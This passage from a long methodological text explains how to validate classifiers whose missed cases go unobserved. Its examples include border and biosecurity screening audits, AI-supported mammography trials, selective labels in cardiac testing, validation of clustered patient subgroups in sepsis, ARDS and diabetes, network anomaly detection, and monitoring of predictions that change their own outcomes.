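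GAO doubted the estimates because the checks were not always random or thorough. At the San Ysidro crossing near San Diego, the programme left out pedestrians and bus passengers, who made up about a third of travellers. At Los Angeles airport, an inspector who watched two queues always chose travellers from the same one. GAO's staff also saw inspectors glance over a vehicle, apparently without questioning the occupants or running the required computer checks. Hasty checks miss violations, which makes the estimated total too low and the share that the agency catches look larger than it is.

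By 2019 the agency's successor, Customs and Border Protection, was reporting an interception rate for private vehicles, its estimate of the share of major violations it catches. GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019) criticises the agency for setting a target below the rate it had reached in each of the previous four years.

Australia surveys some air travellers after they have cleared its checks for food, plants and other items that might carry pests or disease. The Inspector-General of Biosecurity's *Efficacy and adequacy of department's X-ray scanning and detector dog screening techniques* (2022) reports that in January 2020 officers caught 2,981 travellers with such items, while an estimated 39,134 to 90,494 got through. That puts sensitivity, the share of these travellers who were caught, between about 3% and 7%. The range is too wide because it adds up the lower and upper limits for ten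 airports, which are unlikely all to be at the same extreme.

A trial at Perth airport showed how much the number of detections depends on where officers look. The airport began using detector dogs on travellers whom the usual risk profiles had not selected. Between August and December 2018, the dogs' workload rose from 33% of the national standard to 109%, and monthly seizures of undeclared items from travellers screened by the dogs rose from 5 to 61. Seizures from travellers selected by automatic profiling stayed between 22 and 33 a month. A classifier trained only on the profiled travellers would have had no data on the travellers whom profiling missed.

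Agencies sometimes publish a more flattering figure from the same kind of survey. Scoop's *Passenger biosecurity keeping out high-risk goods* (2012) describes a New Zealand survey of more than 8,000 passengers who had passed the airport checks, in which 98.94% carried no medium- or high-risk goods. That percentage is the share of cleared passengers who were correctly cleared, which is a poor guide to sensitivity when offenders are rare. In the example of 100,000 people, 99.9% of those cleared did not have the condition, even though the classifier missed half of the people who had it.

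Random checks take a lot of work when misses are rare, but validators can check more of the cleared cases that scored just below the cut-off, as long as every cleared case has some known chance of being checked. If they check 1 in 10 of the cases near the cut-off and 1 in 100 of the rest, each miss found near the cut-off counts as 10 and each miss found elsewhere counts as 100.

In medicine, nobody would biopsy thousands of healthy people to validate a classifier, but some patients will accept a harmless scan. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial that invited women whose mammograms had been read as normal but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. Those who agreed were randomly assigned to have an MRI or no MRI. This finds many missed cancers for the number of scans, but the trial scanned nobody with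 a lower score, so it could not find cancers that the AI had scored lower. In Norwegian data on a commercial mammogram program, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that only about 45% of the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds had received the program's highest score.

### Planted test items

In a covert test, an agency sends someone through a checkpoint with a forged document or a prohibited item and records whether staff find it. Airports can also test screeners with X-ray software that adds the image of a threat to the scan of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns afterwards that the image was artificial. Both methods give the validator a known number of positive cases, which ordinary operations rarely provide, without requiring anyone to search the public.

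A covert test covers the whole checkpoint, including the scanner, the classifier and the officer who decides whether to open the bag. An inserted image tests whether the screener notices a threat that is visible on the screen, but not whether the machine would have produced a clear image of a real one. If the software inserts the image before a classifier analyses the scan, the classifier may respond to traces of the editing. If the inserted images come from the library that the developers used for training, the test is equivalent to a held-out test.

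Few results are public. Customs and Border Protection covertly tests its scanning equipment, dogs and radiation detectors, among other things, but GAO's 2019 audit leaves out some of the results because the government considers them sensitive. According to *CBP should update internal policies for inspections, GAO says*, the agency's comprehensive assessments omitted 135 of the 213 tests it ran from fiscal year 2013 to 2018. The agency could therefore have overlooked a weakness that showed up only across many tests.

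Tests with planted items also cannot measure a classifier's overall sensitivity, which is the average of its sensitivities to each type of threat, weighted by how common each type is among real threats. The tests measure sensitivity only for the types that someone planted, and the weights are unknown because nobody knows what mix of items real smugglers carry. Suppose a classifier finds 85% of planted items, but 30% of real threats are of kinds that the testers never considered. Its overall sensitivity could be anywhere from about 60%, if it misses all of those, to about 90%, if it finds them all.

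Planting more of the same items reduces only the uncertainty about the 85%. Test designers may also have learned about threats from the same past seizures and training courses as the people who labelled the classifier's data, and would then tend to overlook the same things. An agency can reduce this risk by having outsiders design some of the tests. Random searches also help because they can turn up items that nobody had listed. A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one, because a checkpoint that misses a familiar item has a problem regardless of what else people may be carrying.

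### Cancers that appear between screening rounds

Some missed cases are discovered later. A woman whose mammogram looked normal may find a lump a year later, and doctors call a cancer diagnosed this way between two screenings an interval cancer. The largest trial to use interval cancers to evaluate AI is MASAI, which ran in Sweden's public screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

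Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The researchers counted the interval cancers, including any diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

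| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The numbers of cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

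The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening did not increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly meets the aim but does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger ones (38 against 48), but the researchers present these figures as descriptive only.

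The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening, not from fewer cancers appearing later. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) gives the 80.5%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those raises the measured sensitivity without helping anyone. The European panel thinks real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But cancers that would never have caused harm also tend to be small and contained, so only longer follow-up can show whether finding the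 extra cancers helped.

Nobody checked the women whom either kind of screening cleared, so a cancer that went undetected for the whole period counts as a correct negative result. The true sensitivities may therefore be lower than the table shows. Random assignment largely protects the comparison between the groups, since each should have started with about the same number of hidden cancers. But the trial compares two ways of screening and does not measure the program's sensitivity without a radiologist.

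Interval cancers are also not always visible on the earlier screening mammogram. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases (68.9%), the radiologists found no sign of cancer even in hindsight. Some of those tumours may have been new and others present but invisible, so the validator needs to know whether the target condition includes both kinds before counting them all as misses.

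The Norwegian comparison of two versions of a program shows why this evidence is worth waiting for. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A developer who tested only on cancers that radiologists had found would have reported a clear improvement, although the program had become no better at picking out the ones they missed.

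Security agencies can seldom rely on later outcomes, because a smuggler who gets through has every reason to keep quiet.

### Heart patients whom nobody tested

Emergency doctors can confirm a blocked coronary artery only by further testing, such as threading a thin tube into the heart's arteries. They test a small minority of patients, so the records don't show whether the other patients had a blocked artery.

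In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained a model on the tested patients to predict whether testing would lead to treatment with a stent or bypass surgery. Doctors had tested many patients the model rated low-risk, and those tests rarely led to treatment. They had also left untested many patients it rated high-risk. This second finding did not prove the doctors wrong, because they might have seen something reassuring that wasn't in the records.

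Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked for evidence about the untested patients that did not depend on the model. They tracked these patients after they left the emergency department and found that those with high predicted risk often went on to have serious heart problems or die. They also compared patients who arrived on shifts when doctors tested more with patients who arrived when doctors tested less. Patients do not choose which doctors will be on duty, so the two groups should be similar on average. High-risk patients had better outcomes on the shifts with more testing, while low-risk patients gained nothing from the extra tests. The comparison of shifts is the stronger evidence, because a bad outcome alone does not show that a test would have prevented it.

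A model trained on tested patients can also perform badly on untested ones. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, which Obermeyer co-wrote, describes three models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and were trained on emergency patients who had undergone the artery test. Among such patients, the models had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77 for predicting who would need a stent or bypass. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 visits by untested patients and compared the scores with serious heart problems and deaths in the next 30 days. The AUC was between 0.38 and 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

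Selective testing can produce such a reversal when an ECG cannot show every form of the disease. Suppose 10% of patients have a form that doesn't show on an ECG but causes other alarming signs. Among patients with a normal ECG, doctors test 90% of those who have this form and 10% of those who don't. Half of the tested patients with a normal ECG will then be ill, but only about 1% of the untested ones. Suppose also that 40% of patients with an abnormal ECG have some form of the disease, and that doctors test nearly all of them regardless of other signs. A model trained on tested patients would assign a higher risk to a normal ECG than to an abnormal one (50% against 40%). Among untested patients, however, about 40% of those with an abnormal ECG would be ill, compared with about 1% of those with a normal one.

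The researchers trained models on separate forms of the disease, using Chinese patients who had all had the artery test, and found the pattern they expected. A model for completely blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.71 among the untested American patients. A model for unstable angina, which often doesn't show, had an AUC of 0.31. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest angina scores, 34.3% had serious problems, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest.

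This evidence supports the explanation but does not rule out others. The outcome used for untested patients, a heart problem or death within 30 days, differed from the one used for training and can have other causes. Surgeons may also avoid operating on very frail patients, so a model that predicts surgery could give low scores to the people most likely to die. In the researchers' simulations, a correction like Begg and Greenes's, which gives more weight to under-tested patients, failed when it used only the information available to the model but worked when it also used the information doctors had based their decisions on.

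### Comparing decision makers

Computer scientists call this the problem of selective labels, because a past decision determines which cases have a label. The usual example is bail. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed the court date. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from child welfare, hiring, policing and financial auditing.

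One approach compares decision makers who search or test at different rates, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did with hospital shifts. Suppose two customs officers are each randomly assigned 10,000 travellers. Officer A searches 1,000 and finds 60 with contraband. Officer B searches 3,000 and finds 100. Because the two groups should be alike, at least about 40 people with contraband must have passed A without a search, so A's sensitivity is at most about 60%. It may be much lower, because the 7,000 travellers B did not search may also include people with contraband.

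The calculation fails if A and B work different lanes or flights, or if B searches more carefully. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) examines what differences between decision-makers can show about a classifier's errors. It concludes that the assumptions needed for an exact answer are too strong, so a validator should expect a range.

If every officer lets the same kind of traveller through, the developer can't learn anything about that group by comparing officers. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. They propose using the experts' consistency to fill in missing labels. In security screening, the developer would label travellers "no threat"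 if officers consistently let similar travellers through.

Filling in labels where officers agree may be sensible when they have good reasons, such as long experience of searching similar travellers. But if they have never searched such people, their agreement may only be a shared habit, which the classifier would learn from the filled-in labels. Searching a random few hundred of these travellers would help test whether the officers are right.

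## Testing categories that an algorithm discovered: patient subgroups and anomalies

Clustering and anomaly detection form groups without a definition of what counts as a case, and people decide afterwards what the groups mean. Until they do, there is no target condition, so a validator cannot count missed cases or calculate sensitivity and specificity. A validator can still ask whether the same groups appear again, whether they predict anything, and whether anyone should act on them.

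### Groups from data without groups

To use k-means, a common clustering method, a developer first chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the cases, assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It returns k groups whatever the data look like.

Suppose 80 patients have blood results of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 80, one patient at each value, and each patient's risk of death in per cent is half the blood result. There is no gap anywhere in these data. With k set to four, the best solution is:

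| Group | Blood results | Centre | Average risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 20 | 10.5 | 5% |
| B | 21 to 40 | 30.5 | 15% |
| C | 41 to 60 | 50.5 | 25% |
| D | 61 to 80 | 70.5 | 35% |

Patients with blood results of 20 and 21 have almost the same risk of death but fall into different groups, while those at 21 and 40, with risks of 10.5% and 20%, share a group. A doctor would therefore do better to use the blood result than the group. The groups can still look like a discovery, because patients in group D die almost seven times as often as those in group A, and another hospital with the same spread of results would find the same four groups.

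Anomaly detection has the same weakness. A detector set to flag the 5% of cases furthest from the average will flag the patients at 1, 2, 79 and 80, and it would flag 5% of any other data too.

Developers often choose k with a score for how well the groups separate. The silhouette score compares each case's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, and runs from −1 to 1. In *Deciphering the impact of sepsis phenotypes on improving clinical outcome predictions*, researchers tried two to eight groups, got scores between 0.12 and 0.26, and chose three groups, which scored 0.26 and which two clinical experts approved. A best score that low suggests that the groups overlap heavily, but a high score would not prove much, because the four invented groups above score more than 0.5. The score is also undefined for a single group, so it can't be used to conclude that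 the patients form only one. A better check is to run the algorithm on simulated data with the same averages and correlations but no groups, and see whether the real data separate clearly better.

### Five tests and what each one justifies

| Test | What the validator does | What a pass justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Repeats the clustering on random samples of the same cases | Treating the groups as more than an accident of a few cases |
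| Recovery | Clusters new data afresh, and tries other algorithms | Using the groups to describe patients elsewhere |
| Outside facts | Compares the groups on facts the algorithm did not use, such as later deaths | Using the groups to predict those facts |
| Different response | Compares a treatment's effect between groups in randomised data | Planning a trial, and little more if the analysis came afterwards |
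| Prospective trial | Classifies patients first, then tests treatment by group | Using the groups for that treatment decision in similar patients |

The largest step is from predicting an outcome to choosing a treatment. Martin-Loeches and Zhang (2026), in *Precision medicine in sepsis*, warn that groups with different death rates may respond equally well to a treatment. If a drug prevents a fifth of deaths in every group, it cuts a 40% death rate to 32% and a 5% rate to 4%. The high-risk group has the larger absolute benefit, but a simple severity score would have identified the same patients.

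They also reject the common shortcut of concluding that two groups respond differently because the benefit is statistically significant in one but not in the other. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate by 8 percentage points in group A, with a margin of error of 6, and by 5 points in group B, with a margin of 7. Only the result in A is significant. But researchers need to test the difference between the two effects, which is 3 points with a margin of about 9, so the data give no good reason to treat the groups differently. Martin-Loeches and Zhang want researchers to plan this comparison in advance, run it on randomised data and confirm it in a new trial.

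### Four kinds of sepsis

*Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis* (Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) applied k-means to 20,189 cases of sepsis at 12 Pennsylvania hospitals. It used 29 variables from the first six hours after arrival, including age, blood pressure and kidney function, and found four groups. Alpha patients had the fewest abnormal results, beta patients were older and had more kidney trouble, gamma patients had more inflammation, and delta patients had more liver trouble and shock.

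The groups were stable when the researchers clustered repeated samples. A second method, latent class analysis, also favoured four groups, and so did a fresh clustering of 43,086 later cases from the same hospitals. For a pneumonia study and three treatment trials, however, Seymour and colleagues assigned each patient to the nearest of the original cluster centres. This is a much weaker check, because it puts every patient in one of the four groups even if the new data contain no such pattern. Demerle and colleagues used the same procedure on 549 new patients in an abstract for the *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine* (2020). *Identification and Characterization of Sepsis Phenotypes in an Indian Cohort* describes a fresh clustering that produced four groups, which the researchers then paired with the American ones by distance. This method gives every group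 a match even when the two groups differ, and 74% of the Indian "alpha" group were men, compared with 51% of the original.

The most direct replication appeared in June 2026. Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, followed the original method as closely as they could with 48,246 cases in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo. They clustered each city's patients afresh, sorted the same patients by Seymour and colleagues' centres, and compared the two results using Cohen's kappa:

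κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.32 in Stockholm, 0.37 in Oslo and 0.40 in Oxford. With groups the size of the original ones, a kappa of 0.40 would mean the two sortings agree on about 56% of patients. When Yoon and colleagues sorted the Stockholm patients four times, once with each set of centres (the American one and one from each city), all four results agreed for only 41% of the patients.

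Differences in the data may explain part of this. The European hospitals did not record immature white blood cells, so Yoon and colleagues substituted a related count, and Oslo lacked three of the variables. In the original data, 12 of the 29 variables were missing for more than half of the patients, and software had filled the gaps with estimates. Yoon and colleagues also fixed the number of groups at four, so they did not test whether a different number would carry over better. Even so, a classification meant for use across hospitals has to work despite such differences.

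The groups predicted deaths better. The table gives the share of patients who died within 28 days. For the three European cities, that share includes only deaths in hospital.

| Patients | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 2010 to 2012 | 5% | 13% | 24% | 40% |
| Pennsylvania, 2013 to 2014 | 9% | 11% | 9% | 29% |
| Stockholm | 5% | 13% | 19% | 33% |
| Oxford | 7% | 14% | 12% | 21% |
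| Oslo | 10% | 19% | 18% | 44% |

Delta patients had the highest death rate everywhere. The order of the other groups was less stable even in Pennsylvania, where the gamma group's death rate fell from 24% to 9%, the same as alpha's. Yoon and colleagues point out that one would expect any division of patients by this many measurements to produce groups with different death rates, as in the example of the 80 patients.

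There is little evidence that the subgroups respond differently to treatment. Seymour and colleagues looked for different responses in three randomised trials and found a significant difference in one, a 1,341-patient trial of an intensive resuscitation routine. They did not adjust for multiple comparisons. In simulations that varied that trial's mix of patients, the routine had a 35% chance of appearing beneficial when most patients were alpha, and more than a 60% chance of appearing harmful when half were delta. The simulations redrew patients from the same trial, so they show what would follow if the difference were real but add no evidence that it is.

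Some sepsis trials have instead selected patients by one or two blood markers. Martin-Loeches and Zhang describe ImmunoSep, which gave the drug anakinra to patients with signs of excessive inflammation and interferon gamma to those with signs of a suppressed immune system. Among 276 patients, 35.1% of those on an active drug reached the trial's target for improvement in organ failure, compared with 17.9% on placebo, although deaths did not differ significantly. This supports the strategy as a whole, but each drug went only to its matching group, so the trial could not test whether it would have worked just as well in the other group. *Immunotherapy for sepsis* adds that many patients did not fit neatly into either category.

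### Two kinds of lung failure

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe form of lung failure that doctors diagnose from chest images and oxygen levels. In 2014, Calfee and colleagues used latent class analysis to divide the patients in two American trials into a "hyperinflammatory" group, with high levels of inflammatory markers in the blood, and a "hypoinflammatory" group. *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* reports 90-day death rates of 44% in the hyperinflammatory group and 23% in the hypoinflammatory group in one trial, and 51% and 19% in the other.

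Researchers have since recovered these two groups in many other sets of patients, a better record than the sepsis groups have. However, the same review reports that when researchers grouped patients by markers from the lungs instead of the blood, the new groups did not match the old ones, and the difference in death rates between the new groups (28% against 13%) could have been due to chance. The original groups may therefore describe inflammation in the bloodstream more than the state of the lungs.

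*Bedside identification of subphenotypes in acute respiratory failure (PHIND)* (Reddy, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) classified patients while they were in intensive care, whereas the earlier work used stored data. A benchtop machine measured two inflammatory markers in about an hour. A formula combined these with the blood's bicarbonate level to give the probability that the patient was hyperinflammatory. Of 490 patients in the UK and Ireland, 89 (18%) were above the cut-off of 0.5. After 60 days, 51% of the hyperinflammatory patients and 28% of the others had died. The machine's manufacturer part-funded the study.

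In earlier work, the formula used in PHIND had reproduced the latent class groups with an AUC of 0.94. Reddy and colleagues also checked the machine against a laboratory assay, which they call the reference standard, by putting both sets of measurements through the same formula. These comparisons show whether a bedside test can reproduce the algorithm's groups. The independent evidence comes from the deaths in PHIND, which support using the groups for prognosis.

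The evidence on treatment still comes from reanalyses of old trials. According to *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, hyperinflammatory patients in one trial appeared to benefit from higher ventilator pressure, while the others did not and may have been harmed. Reddy and colleagues list similar findings for fluids and for simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes and differential response to simvastatin* (2018) examines the simvastatin case. A review from October 2026, *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes*, concludes that no rule for prescribing by group is justified yet.

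The PANTHER trial should provide stronger evidence. According to its public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Precision medicine Adaptive Network platform Trial in Hypoxaemic acutE respiratory failuRe* (2025), doctors first determine each patient's group, then randomly assign the patient to simvastatin, the anti-inflammatory drug baricitinib or usual care. Because each group has its own usual-care patients, the trial can measure each drug's effect in each group, which ImmunoSep could not do. If a drug helps both groups equally, doctors won't need to know a patient's group to prescribe it.

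PANTHER enrolled its first patient in November 2025, plans to recruit 1,563 and is due to finish in May 2029. Its main weakness may be the size of the smaller group. If 18% of its patients are hyperinflammatory, as in PHIND, that group will have about 280 patients, or 94 per treatment if the three arms are equal. That is a small number for detecting a moderate difference in deaths, although the trial's main outcome also counts days without organ support. UCSF's *Precision Medicine Adaptive Network Platform Trial in Hypoxemic Acute Respiratory Failure* describes an American trial with a similar design.

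### Diabetes groups against simple measurements

A group can pass most of these tests and still be less useful than the measurements used to form it. In *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes* (2018), Ahlqvist and colleagues clustered 8,980 newly diagnosed patients in southern Sweden using six variables: an antibody test, age at diagnosis, body mass index, long-term blood sugar, and estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance. They found five groups, and found them again in 5,795 patients from three other Swedish and Finnish registers. Patients in the most insulin-resistant group had a higher risk of kidney disease, and patients in a group with low insulin production had more eye disease.

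Dennis and colleagues (2019) replied in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*. They found similar groups among 4,351 patients in one drug trial and checked their results in a second trial of 4,447 patients. The groups differed in how quickly blood sugar control worsened, but age at diagnosis alone explained about as much of the variation. They also differed in their risk of kidney disease, but a standard test of kidney function at the start predicted that risk better than the groups did. Their responses to drugs differed too, but a model that used sex, age, body mass index and blood sugar directly was better at choosing a drug for each patient.

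The reason, as with the 80 patients, is that putting people into groups discards differences between them that carry information about risk. Ahlqvist and colleagues' groups may still help researchers look for separate biological causes, and a doctor can remember five names more easily than a formula, but neither advantage makes the groups better for choosing a drug.

Dennis and colleagues developed the alternative further in 2025 with *A five-drug class model using routinely available clinical features to optimise prescribing in type 2 diabetes*. Their model uses nine routine measurements and no clusters. In UK records, patients who happened to receive the model's top-ranked drug had lower blood sugar a year later than similar patients on other drugs. A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence, since the two sets of patients may have differed in ways the records do not show. Anyone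 validating a discovered group should ask how it compares with a simple model that uses the group's input variables directly.

### Why unusual network traffic is seldom an attack

In computer security, researchers hoped that anomaly detection would catch attacks nobody had seen before. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why so few organisations used such systems despite years of promising research.

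Sommer and Paxson mainly argue that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than things that resemble none of them. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic, so it can find attacks reliably only if its model of normal traffic is nearly complete. Network traffic varies too much for that, and a new backup schedule, a software update or a misconfigured printer can look stranger than a careful intruder who behaves like an ordinary user. Sommer and Paxson use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between detecting unusual traffic and identifying an attack. The person who receives the alarm has to work out whether the unusual traffic is an attack.

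On a network with 10 million connections a day, an anomaly detector that flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise about 10,000 false alarms daily. A film recommendation service can work well despite many wrong guesses, but a security team has to investigate each alarm or start ignoring them.

Sommer and Paxson advise developers of anomaly detectors to target a specific kind of attack, test on real traffic, and find out why the detector succeeds as well as why it fails. Later evaluations suggest that many developers have not followed this advice. Arp and colleagues found that in more than half of the 30 security papers they reviewed, at least part of the evaluation was done only in the laboratory. In the longer version of that study, they also re-examined an anomaly detector made of many small neural networks, using traffic from devices infected with the Mirai malware. A simple rule based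 only on the packet rate did about as well overall, and better when few false alarms were allowed. A detector could therefore score well on this traffic just by detecting a burst of packets, which harmless activity can also produce.

### Traveller groups at European borders

Border agencies want to apply both methods to people. Van Den Meerssche (2021), in *Virtual Borders*, studied two EU-funded pilot projects, iBorderCtrl and Tresspass, and a European Commission strategy that the consultancy Deloitte wrote in 2020. The strategy proposes clustering applicants by "learned similarity" and looking for patterns "not observed as strange before". The developers of iBorderCtrl planned to combine biometric checks, analysis of facial expressions and other data into a risk score, which could lead to closer surveillance or refusal of entry. Their software would also search the records for new patterns,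 so one traveller's crossing could change the next traveller's score.

Van Den Meerssche argues that such software creates its groups instead of finding them, and that the resulting unequal treatment is hard to challenge because the groups match no familiar trait such as ethnicity or sex. (A later section covers the law on passenger data.) He also argues that the designers care whether a score can guide action, not whether it describes the world correctly. This is a fair reading of project documents that promise "actionable risk scores". But even if software invented a group of travellers, we can still check whether its members carry undeclared goods more often than other people.

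Each of the five tests has a version for traveller groups.

| Test | How an agency could run it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Recluster random samples of the same travel records | The software keeps changing, so the agency must freeze a version |
| Recovery | Cluster records from another airport or year afresh | Routes and seasons differ |
| Outside facts | Compare what random searches find in every group | Officers must search people without suspicion |
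| Different response | Within each group, randomly assign travellers to, say, a sniffer dog or an interview | Finds are rare, so the numbers must be large |
| Prospective trial | Randomly assign shifts to select travellers by group or in the usual way, and compare finds per 1,000 searches | Travellers bear the cost of a method that may not work |

Van Den Meerssche reports no results from these tests for the two pilots. His account draws on project websites, presentations, policy papers and an interview with a data analyst at Frontex, the EU's border agency, so it is better evidence of what the designers intended than of how their systems performed.

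The tests of stability and recovery need only records that agencies already hold, but passing them would not justify a search. People who book late, pay in cash and stay for two days might form a stable group at every airport in Europe because many of them are going to funerals. An agency needs the results of random searches to tell them apart from smugglers. It should also check whether membership in the group predicts which searches find contraband better than a simple rule based on the same booking details does, as Dennis and colleagues did in a similar comparison for diabetes.

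## Monitoring a classifier whose decisions change the data it is judged by

A classifier that passed every test before launch can still get worse, because patients, smugglers and scanners change. Organisations therefore keep monitoring it, usually by comparing its flags with what happened later. But once staff act on the flags, what happens later depends partly on the classifier, so the comparison can make it look better or worse than it is.

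### When acting on a warning changes the outcome

Suppose a hospital classifier flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. If nobody saw the flags, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, and so would 10 of the other 900. The table compares this with two ways staff might respond.

| | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Cleared patients who deteriorate | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent positive predictive value |
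|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff do not see the flags | 40 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 80% | 40% |
| Staff treat flagged patients and save 30 | 10 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 50% | 10% |
| Staff give up on flagged patients and lose 30 more | 70 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 88% | 70% |

The classifier flags the same patients in every row, but it appears to perform worst in the row where it helps patients most and best in the row where it harms them most.

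Researchers call predictions that influence their own outcomes "performative". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two medical examples. A warning that a patient will probably return to hospital can prompt care that prevents the return. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which can cause the patient's death.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction for outcomes that treatment prevented. In the second row, 20 patients deteriorated, 10 of them after a flag, and treatment prevented deterioration in another 30. Counting those 30 as correctly flagged deteriorations gives a sensitivity of (10 + 30) / (20 + 30), or 80%, and a positive predictive value of (10 + 30) / 100, or 40%, the same as in the first row.

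But the hospital has to estimate the 30 from how many more patients received treatment because of the alerts and how much the treatment helped them. If it estimated that treatment had saved only 15, the corrected sensitivity would be 71% and the positive predictive value 25%. Estimating the benefit from past records requires accounting for every reason doctors treat some patients and not others, and no test can confirm that the records contain all of those reasons. The method worked well in Ansari and colleagues' simulations, which satisfied its assumptions. The method also requires a single prediction per patient, so it doesn't suit programs that update their scores throughout a hospital stay.

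Hiding the alerts for some randomly chosen patients would avoid the estimate. Ansari and colleagues object that once doctors rely on the alerts, hiding them may put those patients at risk. A less intrusive method compares patients who score just above the cut-off with patients who score just below it. The two groups should be similar except that only the first group triggers alerts. This shows whether the alerts improve outcomes near the cut-off, but not for patients with much higher scores. If the model keeps learning, one patient's treatment can change the next patient's score, which the standard version of the method does not allow for. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops a version for such models and tests it in simulations of heart disease risk.

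### How an accurate prediction can cause harm

In the third row of the table, doctors were assumed to give up on patients, but a reasonable-sounding policy can have the same effect. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give dying patients less radiotherapy because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for patients with the best predicted survival. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds the treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

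In a hypothetical example, 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive with it and 30 without it. If the new policy withholds radiotherapy from the fast-growing group, 20 more patients die within six months. Yet monitoring would show the model's AUC rising from 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

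van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen in a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. Doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and now treat only the group on one side of a cut-off. The mix of patients stays the same. If the new rule favours patients with good predicted outcomes and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC cannot fall. The rule does harm if it takes an effective treatment away from a group. The model's accuracy on past data plays no part in these conditions, so even an excellent result at another hospital gives no protection.

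In this setting, someone who knows the earlier practice can tell from the change in AUC whether the rule helped.

| Earlier practice | New rule | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | Treat patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
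| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

Calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, is more informative in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and the centre now observes 30%, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated before and after launch, the new policy made no difference to outcomes. With more than one feature, though, gains and losses among patients with the same score could cancel out, so a harmful model could stay calibrated.

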